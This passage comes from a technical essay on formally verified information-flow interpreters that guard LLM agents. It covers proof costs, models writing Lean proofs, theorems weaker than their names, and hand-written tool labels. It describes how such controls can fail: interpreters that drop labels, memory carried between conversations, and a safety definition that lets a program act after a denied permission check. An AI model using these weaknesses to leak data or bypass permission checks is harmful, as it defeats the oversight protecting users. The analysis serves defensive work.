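This result assumes that the model's answer depends only on the conversation it receives. If the provider carried information over from earlier conversations, a private prompt in one conversation could influence an answer in a later public one, and the interpreter would label that answer public. Odersky and colleagues state the same requirement for the model that reads secrets in TACIT. An operator can turn off any memory features, but has to either trust that the provider carries nothing else over between conversations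 or run the model locally.

### The cost of a proof

Verification used to take far too much work for most software. The seL4 developers reported in 2009 that verifying roughly 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a 3,000-line interpreter would take about seven person-years, and every new feature would require more verification.

Language models can now write long machine-checked proofs, including proofs of new mathematics. They are well suited to proving the trusted part correct because the checker rejects a wrong proof regardless of who wrote it, so the model stays outside the trusted computing base. An accepted proof can still rest on an unproved assumption, so its axioms need to be checked too. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and Garby and colleagues print that list for each of theirs.

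Recent work on agents is consistent with verification now taking less effort. McCann is the sole author of a proof development with 454 theorems in about 12,000 lines, and Jiang did the work on PerMIT during an internship. This is only indirect evidence, since we can't tell from line or theorem counts how many hours people spent or how much of the proof a model wrote.

Such counts are also a poor measure of assurance. For example, one of McCann's main theorems states that permission checks apply at every level of a tower in which agents supervise other agents. But McCann defines a program at level $n$ the same way for every $n$, so the theorem only repeats the result for a single level. McCann acknowledges this and presents it as a strength of the design.

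A formal definition can also be weaker than its name suggests, and a proof checker will not detect the mismatch. McCann's safety property requires a permission check before any outside action, but a program still counts as safe if the check returns "no" and the program acts anyway. A single check is also enough for all later actions. The product may well be sound, because the runtime model does stop after a refusal and McCann proves separately that a denied action has no outside effect. But someone who relied on the safety theorem's name would overestimate what it proves.

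AI therefore helps much more with finding a proof than with deciding what to prove. But the part that people have to read can be short. LLMbda's 19 evaluation rules take up about three pages, while the proof of one supporting lemma is in a file of more than 12,000 lines. A security reviewer can concentrate on the rules, the definition of noninterference and the assumptions about the model, and let Lean check the rest.

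### Proved code with hand-written labels

An operator might object that this effort secures the part least likely to fail. Specialists write the interpreter once, but people must write labels for every tool and revise them whenever the tools change. In the earlier example, where an engineer is 95% sure of each of six premises, proving one of them raises the chance that all six hold from 74% to only about 77% ($0.95^5$). With 40 tools, each with a 2% chance of a lax label, the labels are a much bigger risk than the interpreter.

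This is the right advice for operators. Somebody with a week to work on the triage agent should check its labels and sink rules, and look for missing ones. But custom interpreters fail more often than the objection implies. An experienced team built CaMeL, and its interpreter still loses labels in several ways. These flaws matter more than a typical label error, because a wrong label affects data from one source, while an interpreter flaw can undo correct labels in every agent that uses the interpreter.

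A runtime's maintainers can verify it once for all its users, but each operator has to judge their own data. Verification makes that judgement easier to review. If the interpreter is proved correct and data still leaks through it, an investigator can look for the cause in the labels, the sink rules, the endorsements and the code that connects the tools. For a typical agent, that is much less to check than every operation in every plan.

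Types can prevent some label errors. A typed library can require every tool to declare a label, so a forgotten label causes a compile error instead of defaulting to public. It can also ensure that only one function can mark data as trusted, which gives reviewers a single place to look. But a type checker can't determine whether a colleague's issue contains a paragraph from a stranger, so somebody who knows the repository still has to choose the label.
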